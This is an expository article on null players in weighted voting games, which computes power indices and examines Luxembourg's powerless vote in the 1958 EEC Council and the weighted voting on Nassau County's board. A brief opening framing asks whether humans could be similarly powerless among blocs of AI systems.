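# Players with voting weight but no power, from Luxembourg in the 1958 EEC Council to humans among AI blocs

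## What it means to have votes but no power

A member of a voting body can hold votes and still have no effect on any decision. This can happen in the many councils, company meetings and international bodies where members cast different numbers of votes and a proposal passes when the votes in favour reach a fixed total. If three blocs hold 33 votes each, a fourth player holds 1, and a proposal needs 51, then any two blocs can pass it with 66 votes. One bloc and the small player have only 34 and lose, so the single vote never changes the result. The standard real example is Luxembourg, which held 1 of 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC) from 1958. The same question arises for humans if a few blocs of AI systems come to hold most of the power in the world, because a small human share might decide the outcome when the blocs disagree or might have no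 effect at all.

*On the Likelihood of Dummy players in Weighted Majority Games* examines how often a player with votes has no influence, and finds the probability "surprisingly high" in bodies with few players.

### Winning coalitions and pivotal players

Game theorists call a body of this kind a weighted voting game. Each player has a weight of zero or more, and the voting rule sets a quota, q. A player may be a person, a state or a bloc whose members always vote the same way. A coalition is any group of players acting together. It wins if its total weight reaches the quota and otherwise loses. The notation [q; w₁, …, wₙ] lists the quota and then the weights, so the body above is [51; 33, 33, 33, 1]. Since no weight is negative, adding a player never turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

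A winning coalition is minimal if it would lose if any one member left. In the example, the minimal winning coalitions are the three pairs of blocs. A player is pivotal for a coalition that wins with the player but loses without it. A null player is not pivotal for any coalition.

These definitions lead to a test that needs only addition. Suppose a player has weight h, and some coalition of the others has total weight T. The player is pivotal for that coalition if T falls short of the quota and T + h reaches it, which is the same as

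q − h ≤ T < q.

A player of weight h is null exactly when no coalition of the other players has a total weight of at least q − h but less than the quota q. In the example, q is 51 and h is 1, so the total would have to be at least 50 but less than 51. The three blocs can only form totals of 0, 33, 66 and 99, so the player is null.

A player's own weight does little to determine whether it has power. Kaniovski and Kurz (2018), in *The average representation*, recall a well-known case in which three voters hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a motion needs more than 50. The small voter again has 1 vote in 100 and the quota is again 51, but now one of the others has exactly 50, which lies inside the window. The voter with 50 can pass a motion with either of the others, while those two have only 50 votes between them and fail without the largest voter. The voter with 1 vote therefore has as much power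 as the voter with 49.

Aziz (2008) proved in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* that a player is null if and only if it belongs to no minimal winning coalition. A member of a minimal winning coalition is pivotal for the rest of that coalition, so it is not null. Conversely, suppose a player is pivotal for some coalition S, so that S loses but the larger coalition of S and the player wins. Remove members from this larger coalition one at a time, as long as those left still win. The player is never removed, because any group left without it would be part of S, and every part of a losing coalition loses. The process therefore stops at a minimal winning coalition that contains the player.

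For a handful of blocs, listing the totals on paper is enough, but with many players either check becomes laborious. Ten other players form 1,024 coalitions, and proving that a player is null means ruling out every one of them, although a single coalition that wins only with the player's votes shows that it is not null. Aziz cites a proof by Matsui and Matsui that finding the null players from a list of weights is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

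### Weak players, outvoted players, veto players and dictators

A null player is easy to confuse with a weak one. In [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], the 1-vote player is weak. It is pivotal only when the 3-vote and 2-vote players vote yes and the 4-vote player votes no, which is one of the eight ways the others can vote. The 1-vote player will seldom matter, but the others still have a reason to care what it wants. They have no such reason to care what the null player in the opening example wants.

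Having no power is different from losing a vote. A bloc of 33 that votes yes while the other two blocs vote no has lost, but its vote would have been decisive if one of them had voted yes. A null player, however, often ends up on the winning side. If all four players in the opening example tossed coins to decide their votes, the small player would agree with the outcome in 8 of the 16 possible divisions, and each bloc would agree with it in 12. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, attribute the null player's 8 out of 16 to "sheer luck". How often a player gets its way is therefore poor evidence of its power, at least without some idea of what would have happened if it had voted differently.

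A veto player is at the other extreme. No coalition can win without it, because all the other players together fall short of the quota. If the opening example required unanimity, with a quota of 100, the player with 1 vote would have a veto, since the three blocs total only 99. A dictator has a veto and can also win alone, which makes every other player null, even large ones. If one shareholder has 60 of 100 votes and the quota is 51, another with 39 is as powerless as one with a single vote.

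### "Dummy" and "null"

Much of the literature calls a null player a "dummy", but the two terms originally had different meanings, as *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains. The difference comes from the wider theory of cooperative games, where a coalition can be worth any amount instead of only winning or losing. A dummy adds to every coalition exactly what it could get alone, while a null player adds nothing. Someone who brings 10 euros to any group and adds nothing else is a dummy but not a null player.

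In a voting game, a dummy is either a null player or a dictator. A coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and a dummy adds to every coalition it joins exactly what it is worth alone. If it is worth 0 alone, it never adds anything, so it is a null player. If it is worth 1 alone, it must add 1 to every coalition it joins, which is possible only if every coalition without it loses, so it is a dictator. Writers almost always use "dummy" to mean the powerless player, so "null player" is the safer term.

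John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, noted in 1944 that a player may belong to no minimal winning coalition. The term "dummy player" came later, and *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* credits Lloyd Shapley as presumably the first to use it. Shapley then studied the general class of games in which a coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent" in *Simple Games* (1954). Weighted voting games are the games in that class that can be defined by a quota and a list of weights.

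Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, took a different approach in 1946, with a future world assembly in mind. He measured a voter's power by how far the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. A null player's chance is exactly one half, so its power is zero. Penrose's work was then forgotten, as Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement*. Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different measure in 1954, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered much of Penrose's approach starting in 1965.

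### The two indices

Those efforts left two standard measures. The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the share of all coalitions of the other players for which a given player is pivotal. With n players in the game, the others can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions (counting the empty one), so

Penrose-Banzhaf index = (number of coalitions for which the player is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

If every player votes yes or no by the toss of a coin, this is the probability that the player's vote decides the outcome.

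The Shapley-Shubik index starts from orderings. Imagine that the players join a coalition one after another, and note who brings the total up to the quota. The index is the share of all n! orderings in which that is the given player. Suppose the player is pivotal for a coalition of s others. Those s can arrive ahead of it in s! orders, and the remaining n − s − 1 can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. Hence

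Shapley-Shubik index = sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! over all coalitions for which the player is pivotal.

In the game [6; 4, 2, 2, 1], players A, B, C and D have 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a coalition needs 6 to win. The minimal winning coalitions are A with B and A with C. D is null because its vote would matter only if the others in a coalition had exactly 5 votes, and they can only have 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. A has a veto because B, C and D together have only 5. A is pivotal for six of the eight coalitions of the other players, those that contain B or C. B and C are each pivotal for two coalitions, A alone and A with D. When the players join one at a time, A is pivotal unless it joins before both B and C, in which case the first of those two to join is pivotal.

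| Player | Weight | Pivotal for (of 8 coalitions) | Penrose-Banzhaf index | Pivotal in (of 24 orderings) | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 3/4 | 16 | 2/3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/6 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Penrose-Banzhaf figures add up to 5/4. When they are rescaled to add up to 1, A has 60 per cent of the power, compared with 67 per cent on the Shapley-Shubik index. Felsenthal and Machover trace disagreements of this kind to two ideas of what power is. Penrose treats it as influence over whether a proposal passes, while Shapley and Shubik treat it as the share a player can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Felsenthal and Machover favour the first idea and doubt that the second is coherent, but other scholars still use both.

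### Why the zero does not depend on the index

The dispute does not affect D. Each index is a sum with one positive term for every coalition for which the player is pivotal, and the indices differ only in how much they count each term. A null player's sum is therefore zero because it has no terms, while any other player has at least one term and so a positive sum.

In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) require any reasonable measure of the power that a voting rule confers to give zero to null players and only to null players. They object to the older indices because in a unanimous vote of three equal players nobody is pivotal, although each has helped to bring about the result. Their own measure gives credit for such partial contributions, but it also gives null players zero.

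Two less common indices, the Deegan-Packel and the Holler-Packel, count only minimal winning coalitions (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*). Null players are exactly the players who belong to no minimal winning coalition, so both indices are zero for them and for no one else. However, in the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the Holler-Packel index ranks the player with 20 votes below the players with 15, which many scholars regard as a serious defect.

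Kaniovski and Kurz built two indices by averaging all the sets of weights that produce the same winning coalitions. These indices are an exception because they give a null player a positive number. Kaniovski and Kurz treat this as a shortcoming and fix it by dropping null players before they compute anything.

The nucleolus, a bargaining solution that Napel also covers, always gives a null player zero, but it can also give zero to a player who is not null. It divides a prize of 1 so as to make the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, where a complaint is the gap between what a coalition could win and what its members receive. In [6; 4, 2, 2, 1] it gives everything to A. Every winning coalition contains A, so none has a complaint if A receives the whole prize. If B, C or D gets anything, then either A with B or A with C receives less than 1 and has a complaint. B and C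 get nothing even though they are not null, because A needs only one of them and can play them off against each other.

A null player's score of zero does not depend on how the other players are likely to vote, because its own vote would not change the result in any possible division. The most common complaint about power indices, that real voters do not toss coins, therefore applies only to positive values, which depend on how likely one takes each division to be. Abizadeh and Vetta point out that even a player who is not null can have no actual power, if it loses every division that ever occurs. Felsenthal and Machover accept that the indices leave out diplomacy, preferences and alliances, and defend them mainly as tools for designing and judging voting rules.

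Neither index can test whether the game describes the situation correctly. The real rule may have another condition besides the quota, and a player whose vote never changes the result may still have influence in other ways. The list of players may also be wrong. If one of the three blocs of 33 in the opening example is really two blocs, with 17 and 16 votes, then a bloc of 33 and the bloc of 17 together have 50 votes, and the player with a single vote decides whether they win.

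## Luxembourg in the EEC Council, 1958 to 1972

The EEC began in 1958 with six member states: Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. One minister from each sat in the Council, which took most of the Community's important decisions. On many subjects the Council could act only on a proposal from the Commission, an executive body independent of the six governments. Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, signed in Rome in 1957, set the ministers' voting rules. When a decision required a qualified majority, France, Germany and Italy cast 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A Commission proposal passed with at least 12 of the 17 votes, so the weighted voting game was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

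Luxembourg had a large voting weight for its population, but its vote could not change the result of any decision under this rule. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, calculates that Luxembourg had one vote for its 310,000 people, while West Germany had one for every 13.6 million. Vignes (2006), in *Le calcul de la majorité qualifiée, un casse-tête pour 1996*, describes the weighting as an advantage for the small members at the expense of the large ones, which is true of Belgium and the Netherlands but not of Luxembourg.

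### The parity proof

Luxembourg is pivotal only if the other states in favour have exactly 11 votes, one short of the 12 required. Each of the other five states has an even number of votes, so no group of them can total 11, and Luxembourg is therefore a null player.

If all the numbers are halved, the other five states have 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 votes, Luxembourg has half a vote, and the quota is 6. Any group of the other five that falls short of the quota does so by at least one whole vote, so adding Luxembourg's half vote never makes it a winning coalition. The minimal winning coalitions are the three large states together, and any two large states with both Belgium and the Netherlands.

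The result depends on a single vote in the quota. At a quota of q, Luxembourg is pivotal when the others total exactly q − 1. The other five can form every even total from 0 to 16, so Luxembourg is null at every even quota and pivotal for at least one coalition at every odd one. The quotas on either side of 12 give these results by direct count:

| Quota | Total the others need for Luxembourg to be pivotal | Coalitions with that total (of 32) | Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf index | Belgium's Penrose-Banzhaf index |
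|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 6 | 6/32 | 6/32 |
| 12 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 6/32 |
| 13 | 12 | 4 | 4/32 | 4/32 |

With a quota of 11 or 13, Luxembourg would have had exactly as much power as Belgium, which had twice its votes, because the three small states would have been interchangeable. With a quota of 11, two large states would have needed any two small ones. With a quota of 13, three large states would have needed any one small state, and two large states would have needed all three. A small change in the weights could also have given Luxembourg power. If France had held 5 votes instead of 4, then France, Germany and Belgium would have had 11 between them, and Luxembourg could have completed the majority.

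Luxembourg was also a null player under Article 203 of the same Treaty, even though one of the other states' weights there was odd. The article set separate weights for the section of the budget that covered the European Social Fund, and these closely followed each state's contribution to the Fund. Germany and France had 32 votes each, Italy 20, Belgium 8, the Netherlands 7 and Luxembourg 1, and a decision needed 67. Luxembourg would have been pivotal only if the other states in favour had totalled exactly 66, which was impossible. Germany and France together have 64, and adding the Netherlands, the smallest of the other three, brings the total to 71. If only one of Germany and France is in favour, the total is 67 when Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all join and at most 60 otherwise.

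### The rules the textbook version omits

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* argues that the usual account of Luxembourg as powerless in the Council from 1958 to 1972 describes only one of the Council's voting rules. When the Treaty called for a qualified majority but did not require a Commission proposal, a decision needed 12 votes cast by at least four states. France, Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. This is the only coalition in which Luxembourg was pivotal, because the other states' votes could never total 11. The two conditions together are equivalent to a single weighted game, [10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1], in which the three large states have 9 votes in total and Luxembourg supplies the tenth.

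Other decisions did not use weights at all. The default rule in Article 148 was a majority of the members, which meant four states out of six, and some matters required unanimity. Counting coalitions under each rule gives Luxembourg the following power:

| Rule | Coalitions for which Luxembourg was pivotal (of 32) | Penrose-Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 votes, on a Commission proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
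| 12 votes from at least four states | 1 | 1/32 | 1/60 |
| Majority of members | 10 | 10/32 | 1/6 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1/32 | 1/6 |

Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf index is the same under the four-state rule and unanimity because under each, only one coalition of other states needs its vote. But its position in practice was very different. Under unanimity, that coalition was all five other states, so Luxembourg could block anything they agreed on. Under the four-state rule, its vote mattered only when the three large states agreed and both Belgium and the Netherlands opposed them.

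Even where the 12-vote rule applied, Article 149 allowed the Council to amend a Commission proposal only by a unanimous vote. Luxembourg's vote could not affect whether the Commission's original text passed, but it could block any change the other ministers wanted. If it did, they had to accept the text as it stood, reject it, or persuade the Commission to alter it.

The four-state rule also appeared in the *Merger Treaty* of 1965, which gave the EEC and the other two European Communities a single Council and a single Commission. The treaty applied the same weights to certain decisions under the coal and steel treaty and required 12 votes from at least four members, so Luxembourg had a little power in those decisions.

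### The veto before and after 1966

The 12-vote rule mostly did not apply in the first eight years. The Treaty phased in the common market over a transitional period, and until the end of 1965 most important decisions required unanimity. From the start, however, the Council could set the salaries of commissioners and judges and approve the Commission's accounts by qualified majority. These decisions did not require a Commission proposal, so the four-state rule applied to them. Felsenthal and Machover's *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers* therefore slightly overstates the restriction when it says that the Treaty excluded qualified majority voting until 1966.

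In a few areas Luxembourg had no power even in this early period. Article 7 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* let the Council make rules against discrimination on grounds of nationality by qualified majority, on a Commission proposal, with no waiting period. After the fourth year the Council could change its officials' conditions of employment in the same way. Luxembourg also had no power in the separate vote on the Social Fund's budget. Deniau (1984), in *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities*, is closer to the treaty's text when he writes that unanimity applied to "a large number" of decisions.

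Majority voting was due to spread to many more subjects on 1 January 1966. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, opposed this change and a plan to give the Commission and the European Parliament more control over money. France withdrew from the Council at the start of July 1965 and stayed away for about six months, a boycott known as the empty chair crisis. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, held the Council presidency in January 1966 and chaired the meetings that ended the boycott. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* credits him with a decisive part in the settlement.

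That settlement, the Luxembourg Compromise, covered decisions that the Council could take by majority on a Commission proposal, which were exactly the decisions in which Luxembourg's vote had no effect. If a state's "very important interests" were at stake, the members would try for a reasonable time to find a solution acceptable to all. France added that discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement and left the Treaty's voting rules unchanged.

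In practice the French view prevailed. Governments came to treat unanimity as the normal procedure and, according to CVCE, invoked the compromise even over minor issues. König and Bräuninger (1998), in *The Inclusiveness of European Decision Rules*, hold that the compromise gave every member a veto until the mid-1980s. This veto depended on the other states choosing to respect it. In May 1982 the Council outvoted the United Kingdom on farm prices although the British government had invoked a vital national interest. If its partners had disregarded a Luxembourg veto in the same way before 1973, Luxembourg's voting weight would not have let it block the decision.

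### How often the zero can have mattered

The 12-vote rule applied widely in law for only seven of the fifteen years, from 1966 to 1972. Felsenthal and Machover write that the Council used it in those years only "on rare occasions". Deniau reports that after the compromise the ministers took majority votes only on administrative and budgetary measures, and the four-state rule applied to some of these. These accounts give no figure for the period, but later figures give an idea of the scale. König and Bräuninger cite a Council statement, made during 1986, that it had adopted 40 legislative proposals by qualified majority, three times the total for 1985. The number passed 100 by the end of the year. This implies only about 13 in 1985, when the Council had ten members and was already moving away from the veto, so it probably adopted very few this way in a typical year of the late 1960s.

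Even in those few votes, Luxembourg lost less by being powerless than one might expect. With a quota of 11, it would have been pivotal for 6 of the 32 coalitions, so if every state had voted at random, it would have decided fewer than one vote in five. A different quota would therefore probably have let Luxembourg decide very few results, and perhaps none.

Ministers who know they could be outvoted may settle early, an effect that a count of votes can miss. Deniau notes that the risk of a majority decision made unanimous agreement easier to reach. If the threat of a vote shaped bargaining, a state that nobody needed for a majority was in a weaker position even when no vote took place. The general veto after 1966 would also have reduced this effect, because the threat of a vote was seldom credible.

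### Whether the drafters intended it

Most specialists assume that the drafters made a mistake. Felsenthal and Machover call the result "a bit of a blunder", and Leech calls it an "apparent error". They infer this from the outcome rather than from evidence about the negotiations, since it is hard to see why anyone would give a state a vote that could never count. *The Weighted Voting Rule in the EU's Council of Ministers, 1958-95* (Felsenthal and Machover, 1997) compares each member's power with its votes and population in every phase of enlargement. Such a comparison can show that power did not follow the weights, but it cannot show what the negotiators knew.

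There is another possible explanation. According to a later account of the negotiations, the three Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) were not to be able to block together what a single large state could not block alone. A large state was to be able to block with the help of either Belgium or the Netherlands, but Luxembourg's vote alone was not to be enough to permit a veto. Suppose this last aim meant that a large state and Luxembourg could not block together. Then Luxembourg had to be null, whatever numbers the drafters chose:

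- The three large states win alone, because the Benelux countries cannot block them.
- Two large states win with Belgium and the Netherlands, because the third large state and Luxembourg cannot block them.
- Two large states lose if they have Luxembourg and only one of the other two small states, because the remaining large state and the remaining small one can block.
- A coalition with only one large state loses, because two large states can block if one of them can do so with Belgium.

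Luxembourg's vote makes no difference in any of these cases. On this reading, the negotiators made no arithmetic error, and Luxembourg's lack of power followed from what they wanted. They could still have missed this consequence, since each of their aims looks reasonable on its own.

Papers that might settle the question survive. One is the proposal on the weights by the heads of delegation (Comité des Chefs de délégation), *Proposition concernant la pondération des voix au sein du Conseil de Ministres*, dated 19 September 1956. It is among the French economist Robert Marjolin's papers at the Fondation Jean Monnet in Lausanne, where readers need special permission to consult it.

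During the crisis of 1965, Luxembourg's government regarded majority voting as a way to avoid "the excesses of the absolute veto", as Deschamps (2006), in *More than 'honest brokers'*, recounts from diplomatic records. It thus favoured giving up its veto for a rule under which it could not block any Commission proposal. Perhaps nobody in the government had worked this out, but a small state could also have had good reasons to accept the change. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, argued that strong common institutions protected small countries from domination by large ones, and a veto for Luxembourg also meant a veto for France. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* suggests that Luxembourg may have counted on its Benelux partners to give it a say, although Deschamps shows that the three countries disagreed over how to handle France in 1965.

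Steven Brams and Paul Affuso published the earliest analysis of the 1958 Council cited here in 1976, after the rule had lapsed, though Leech credits the discovery to their 1985 article. They also noticed that the four-state rule gave Luxembourg some power, a point that most later writers left out. Leech writes that Luxembourg had no power over "any decision taken by QMV" (qualified majority voting), but this is true only of decisions on Commission proposals.

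### The 1973 enlargement and the paradox of new members

When Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973, the members revised the voting weights. The amended Article 148, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community*, gave 10 votes each to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, 5 each to Belgium and the Netherlands, 3 each to Denmark and Ireland, and 2 to Luxembourg. A Commission proposal needed 41 of the 58 votes. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but it was no longer a null player.

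With 2 votes, Luxembourg is pivotal when the other members of a coalition have 39 or 40 votes. They cannot have 39, because Denmark and Ireland have 3 votes each, the rest have multiples of 5, and adding 3 or 6 to a multiple of 5 never gives 39. They can reach 40 in five ways: the four large states together, or any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg is therefore pivotal for 5 of the 256 coalitions of the other eight members. Its Penrose-Banzhaf index rose from 0 to 5/256, or about 0.0195, matching Felsenthal and Machover's figure. Its Shapley-Shubik index rose from 0 to 1/105, or about 0.0095.

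Luxembourg's second vote did not cause this gain. With one vote and the same quota, Luxembourg would have been pivotal for the same five coalitions, because each falls exactly one vote short. One of these coalitions consists of Luxembourg's five original partners, which had 16 votes in the old Council and needed only 12. In the new Council they had 40 votes and needed 41, so they could not outvote the three newcomers without Luxembourg.

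A member's power can increase when others join, even though its share of the votes shrinks. Brams named this effect the paradox of new members in 1975, and Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, found real cases in the Council and in the United States Electoral College. The effect can happen because a member's power depends on which vote totals the others can form, rather than on its share of the votes alone, and new members and a new quota change those totals.

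One of Brams and Affuso's examples shows that a newcomer can increase a large player's power without being a useful partner to it. In [4; 3, 2, 2], any two players win, so all three have equal power. Adding a player with 1 vote raises the simple-majority quota from 4 to 5. The large player and the newcomer have only 4 votes together, and the large player can win with either of the others without the newcomer. But the two players with 2 votes can no longer win as a pair, and the easiest way for either to reach a majority is now to join the large player. The large player's Shapley-Shubik index rises from 1/3 to 5/12.

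Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, tested this example with student volunteers. Groups of three or four bargained over 120 points. A randomly chosen member proposed a division, and the group voted on it. The theory predicted that the large player's average payoff would rise from 40 points to about 45 when the fourth player joined. In a second comparison, the original quota of 5 gave the large player a veto, which the newcomer's arrival removed, and the theory predicted that the other two players would gain. Average earnings moved in the predicted direction in both comparisons, so the paradox can affect what people receive in bargaining as well as index values.

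For Luxembourg, the paradox arises only on Commission proposals. On other qualified-majority decisions, the new rule required 41 votes from at least six members. Luxembourg was pivotal for 8 of the 256 possible coalitions of the other eight members. Four of these contained three large states, Belgium and the Netherlands, and the other four contained all four large states and one smaller state. Its Penrose-Banzhaf index was therefore 1/32, the same as under the old four-state rule, while its Shapley-Shubik index fell slightly, from 1/60 to 1/63.

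Luxembourg kept its 2 votes through the next three enlargements, but its power on Commission proposals continued to move, as the figures in Felsenthal and Machover show:

| Enlargement | Luxembourg's votes | Quota | Share of votes | Penrose-Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 (original six) | 1 of 17 | 12 | 5.9% | 0 |
| 1973 | 2 of 58 | 41 | 3.4% | 0.0195 |
| 1981 | 2 of 63 | 45 | 3.2% | 0.0508 |
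| 1986 | 2 of 76 | 54 | 2.6% | 0.0195 |
| 1995 | 2 of 87 | 62 | 2.3% | 0.0229 |

When Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg's index more than doubled and equalled those of Denmark and Ireland, which had 3 votes each. When Spain and Portugal joined five years later, the index fell back to its 1973 level. The quota stayed close to 71 per cent of the total votes throughout.

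## Nassau County, where a fifth of the votes carried no power

A player can be null with a much larger share of the votes than the 6 per cent or so that Luxembourg held in the Council. The usual example is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, a suburban county on Long Island, next to New York City. The county had used weighted voting since 1917, as the federal judge Neaher recounts in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984). The board had six members, two from the town of Hempstead and one from each of four other places. Teaching texts such as Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* give each Hempstead supervisor 31 votes, Oyster Bay 28, North Hempstead 21, and the small cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove 2 each. These weights, which date from 1964, add up to 115, so a simple majority is 58 and the game is [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2].

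Any two of the three largest members can pass a motion, since even the smallest such pair has 31 + 28 = 59 votes. One of the three with all the smaller members has at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56 votes and loses. A coalition therefore wins exactly when it contains at least two of the three largest members. North Hempstead has 18 per cent of the votes but no power, while Oyster Bay, with only seven more votes, has as much power as either Hempstead supervisor.

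Long Beach and Glen Cove are also null players, and the three gain nothing by combining. As a bloc they would have 25 votes, more than a fifth of the total, but they would change the result only if the other members in favour had between 33 and 57 votes. The three large members can form totals of 0, 28, 31, 59, 62 and 90, none of which is in that range. The same is true of null players in any game. Adding them to a coalition one at a time never changes the result, so adding them all at once cannot change it either.

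### Banzhaf's argument

John Banzhaf set out his index in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), where he used the Nassau board to show that weighted voting could be unfair. A year earlier the US Supreme Court had ruled that the districts of a state legislature must have roughly equal populations, the principle of "one person, one vote". Many New York counties gave every town one seat on the county board regardless of population. Weighted voting seemed an easy fix, because each town could keep its supervisor, who would cast votes in proportion to the town's population. By the early 1980s, according to Neaher, 24 of the state's 57 counties outside New York City used it.

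Banzhaf objected that this equalises the wrong thing. A supervisor casts all his votes together, and they matter only when they change the result. His power is therefore his ability to change results, which need not grow in proportion to his votes. Nassau's charter gave each place one vote for every 10,000 inhabitants and ignored fractions, as the trial judge Pittoni explains in *Franklin v. Krause* (1972). The weights of the smaller places followed population closely. Yet with a quota of 58, three members shared all the power equally, and the other three, who represented at least 250,000 people, had none.

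### Was the quota really 58?

Court records suggest that the board's votes did not total 115. With that total, Hempstead's 62 votes would have been 54 per cent, but the charter barred any town from casting more than half. In *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, put Hempstead's share at 49.6 per cent, which is 62 out of 125.

The cap on Hempstead's votes would explain the missing ten. The other four members had 53 votes. If Hempstead's population entitled it to 72, the total was 125, and Hempstead's share was 57.6 per cent, close to the 57.12 per cent of the population that the court reported. The cap then cut Hempstead to 62 votes, but the ten it lost stayed in the total. On this reading a majority was 63. The court's complaint that Hempstead's supervisors were "presently barred from exercise of a majority vote" supports this, because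 with a quota of 58 their 62 votes would have passed anything.

With a quota of 63, the two Hempstead supervisors are one vote short, and any other member can supply it. Nobody is null:

| Supervisor | Votes | Coalitions for which pivotal, quota 58 (of 32) | Coalitions for which pivotal, quota 63 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, each of two | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 | 7 |
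| Long Beach | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The textbook calculation correctly shows that a player with 18 per cent of the votes can have no power, but the board probably never used the voting rule it assumes.

### The New York courts

Banzhaf's argument reached the Court of Appeals in a dispute over two rural counties, Washington and Saratoga. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), Chief Judge Fuld accepted Banzhaf's definition of voting power and made it the constitutional test. A representative's power to affect legislation by his own vote had to correspond roughly to the share of the population he represented. Fuld gave two examples of plans that would fail. In one, a single legislator casts 60 per cent of the votes under simple majority rule and is a dictator. In the other, a legislator who represents 5 per cent of the population can never cast a decisive vote, which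 makes him a null player.

Fuld wrote that nobody could tell without a computer analysis whether either county's plan had this defect, and that the boards had to supply one but had not. Judge Breitel dissented. He agreed that the evidence was missing but thought a plan's challengers should have to produce it. He also defended weighted voting on practical grounds, because the alternatives were a very large board or districts in which bigger neighbours would outvote small towns.

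In the Nassau case, voters argued instead that Hempstead had most of the county's people but less than half of the board's vote. The New York Appellate Division accepted this in *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1969) and found it unnecessary to hear evidence on Fuld's test. The Court of Appeals also ruled for Hempstead's voters the next year, and ordered a new plan after the 1970 census.

The board's new plan made Fuld's test county law. The charter now measured a supervisor's power by the mathematical possibility of his casting a decisive vote. It also required that each town's or city's share of voting power "shall be greater than zero", which in effect outlawed null players. The new weights were 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2, with a quota of 71 out of 130.

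Pittoni rejected this plan. He noted the plaintiffs' complaint that it was a "warmed over version" of the old one, and if the old quota was 63, they were right, because the new numbers did not change which coalitions could win. Under both plans, the winning coalitions are those that include three of the four largest members, the two Hempstead supervisors and either city, or one Hempstead supervisor with Oyster Bay and both cities.

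The New York Court of Appeals nevertheless upheld the county's weighted voting plan in *Franklin v. Krause* (1973). It relied on a more flexible standard for local government and on the computer analysis, which put every municipality's share of power within 3.8 percentage points of its share of the population. This measure is poor at detecting null players. Glen Cove had 1.8 per cent of the population, so even if its supervisor had had no power, the gap would have been only 1.8 points, smaller than four of the five gaps the court accepted. Later plaintiffs wanted to divide each gap by the municipality's population share, which would show a null player as a shortfall of 100 per cent, but Neaher's court refused to reopen the question.

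### How Glen Cove lost its vote

The 1980 census led to new weights of 30 and 28 for Hempstead's two supervisors, 22 for Oyster Bay, 15 for North Hempstead, 7 for Long Beach and 6 for Glen Cove, with a quota of 65. The county's analysis treated the two Hempstead supervisors as independent. On that basis, Glen Cove could turn one of the 32 possible coalitions of the other supervisors from losing to winning. That coalition consisted of the Hempstead supervisor with 30 votes, Oyster Bay and Long Beach, who together had 59 votes and needed Glen Cove's 6 to reach the quota. This gave Glen Cove 1.92 per cent of the power, close to its 1.86 per cent of the population.

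That coalition exists only if Hempstead's supervisors disagree. Spatt reports in *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1993) that voters who later sued the county said the two voted as a partisan bloc most of the time, if not always. Banzhaf had made the related point that Hempstead's power was not simply the sum of its two supervisors' power.

If Hempstead's two supervisors always vote together, the game becomes [65; 58, 22, 15, 7, 6]. Hempstead and Glen Cove together have 64 votes, one too few to win. Hempstead wins with any of the other three, and everyone else combined has only 50 votes. Glen Cove is therefore null, while Long Beach, with just one more vote, has as much power as Oyster Bay with 22. For matters that needed two-thirds, the quota was 72, and Long Beach was null as well because Hempstead and both cities together had only 71 votes.

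In 1984 Neaher's court held that a Glen Cove resident could not challenge the plan, because her city had more than its share of power and she had suffered no injury. The excess was 0.06 percentage points and depended entirely on Hempstead's supervisors sometimes voting against each other.

### The Supreme Court and the end of weighted voting in Nassau

The federal courts were less receptive to Banzhaf than Fuld had been. In 1971 the US Supreme Court declined to use his method in an Indiana case because it was theoretical and ignored party, race and past voting. The Court considered the question again in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). New York City's Board of Estimate had three members elected by the whole city, with two votes each, and the presidents of the five boroughs, with one vote each, even though Brooklyn had more than six times as many people as Staten Island.

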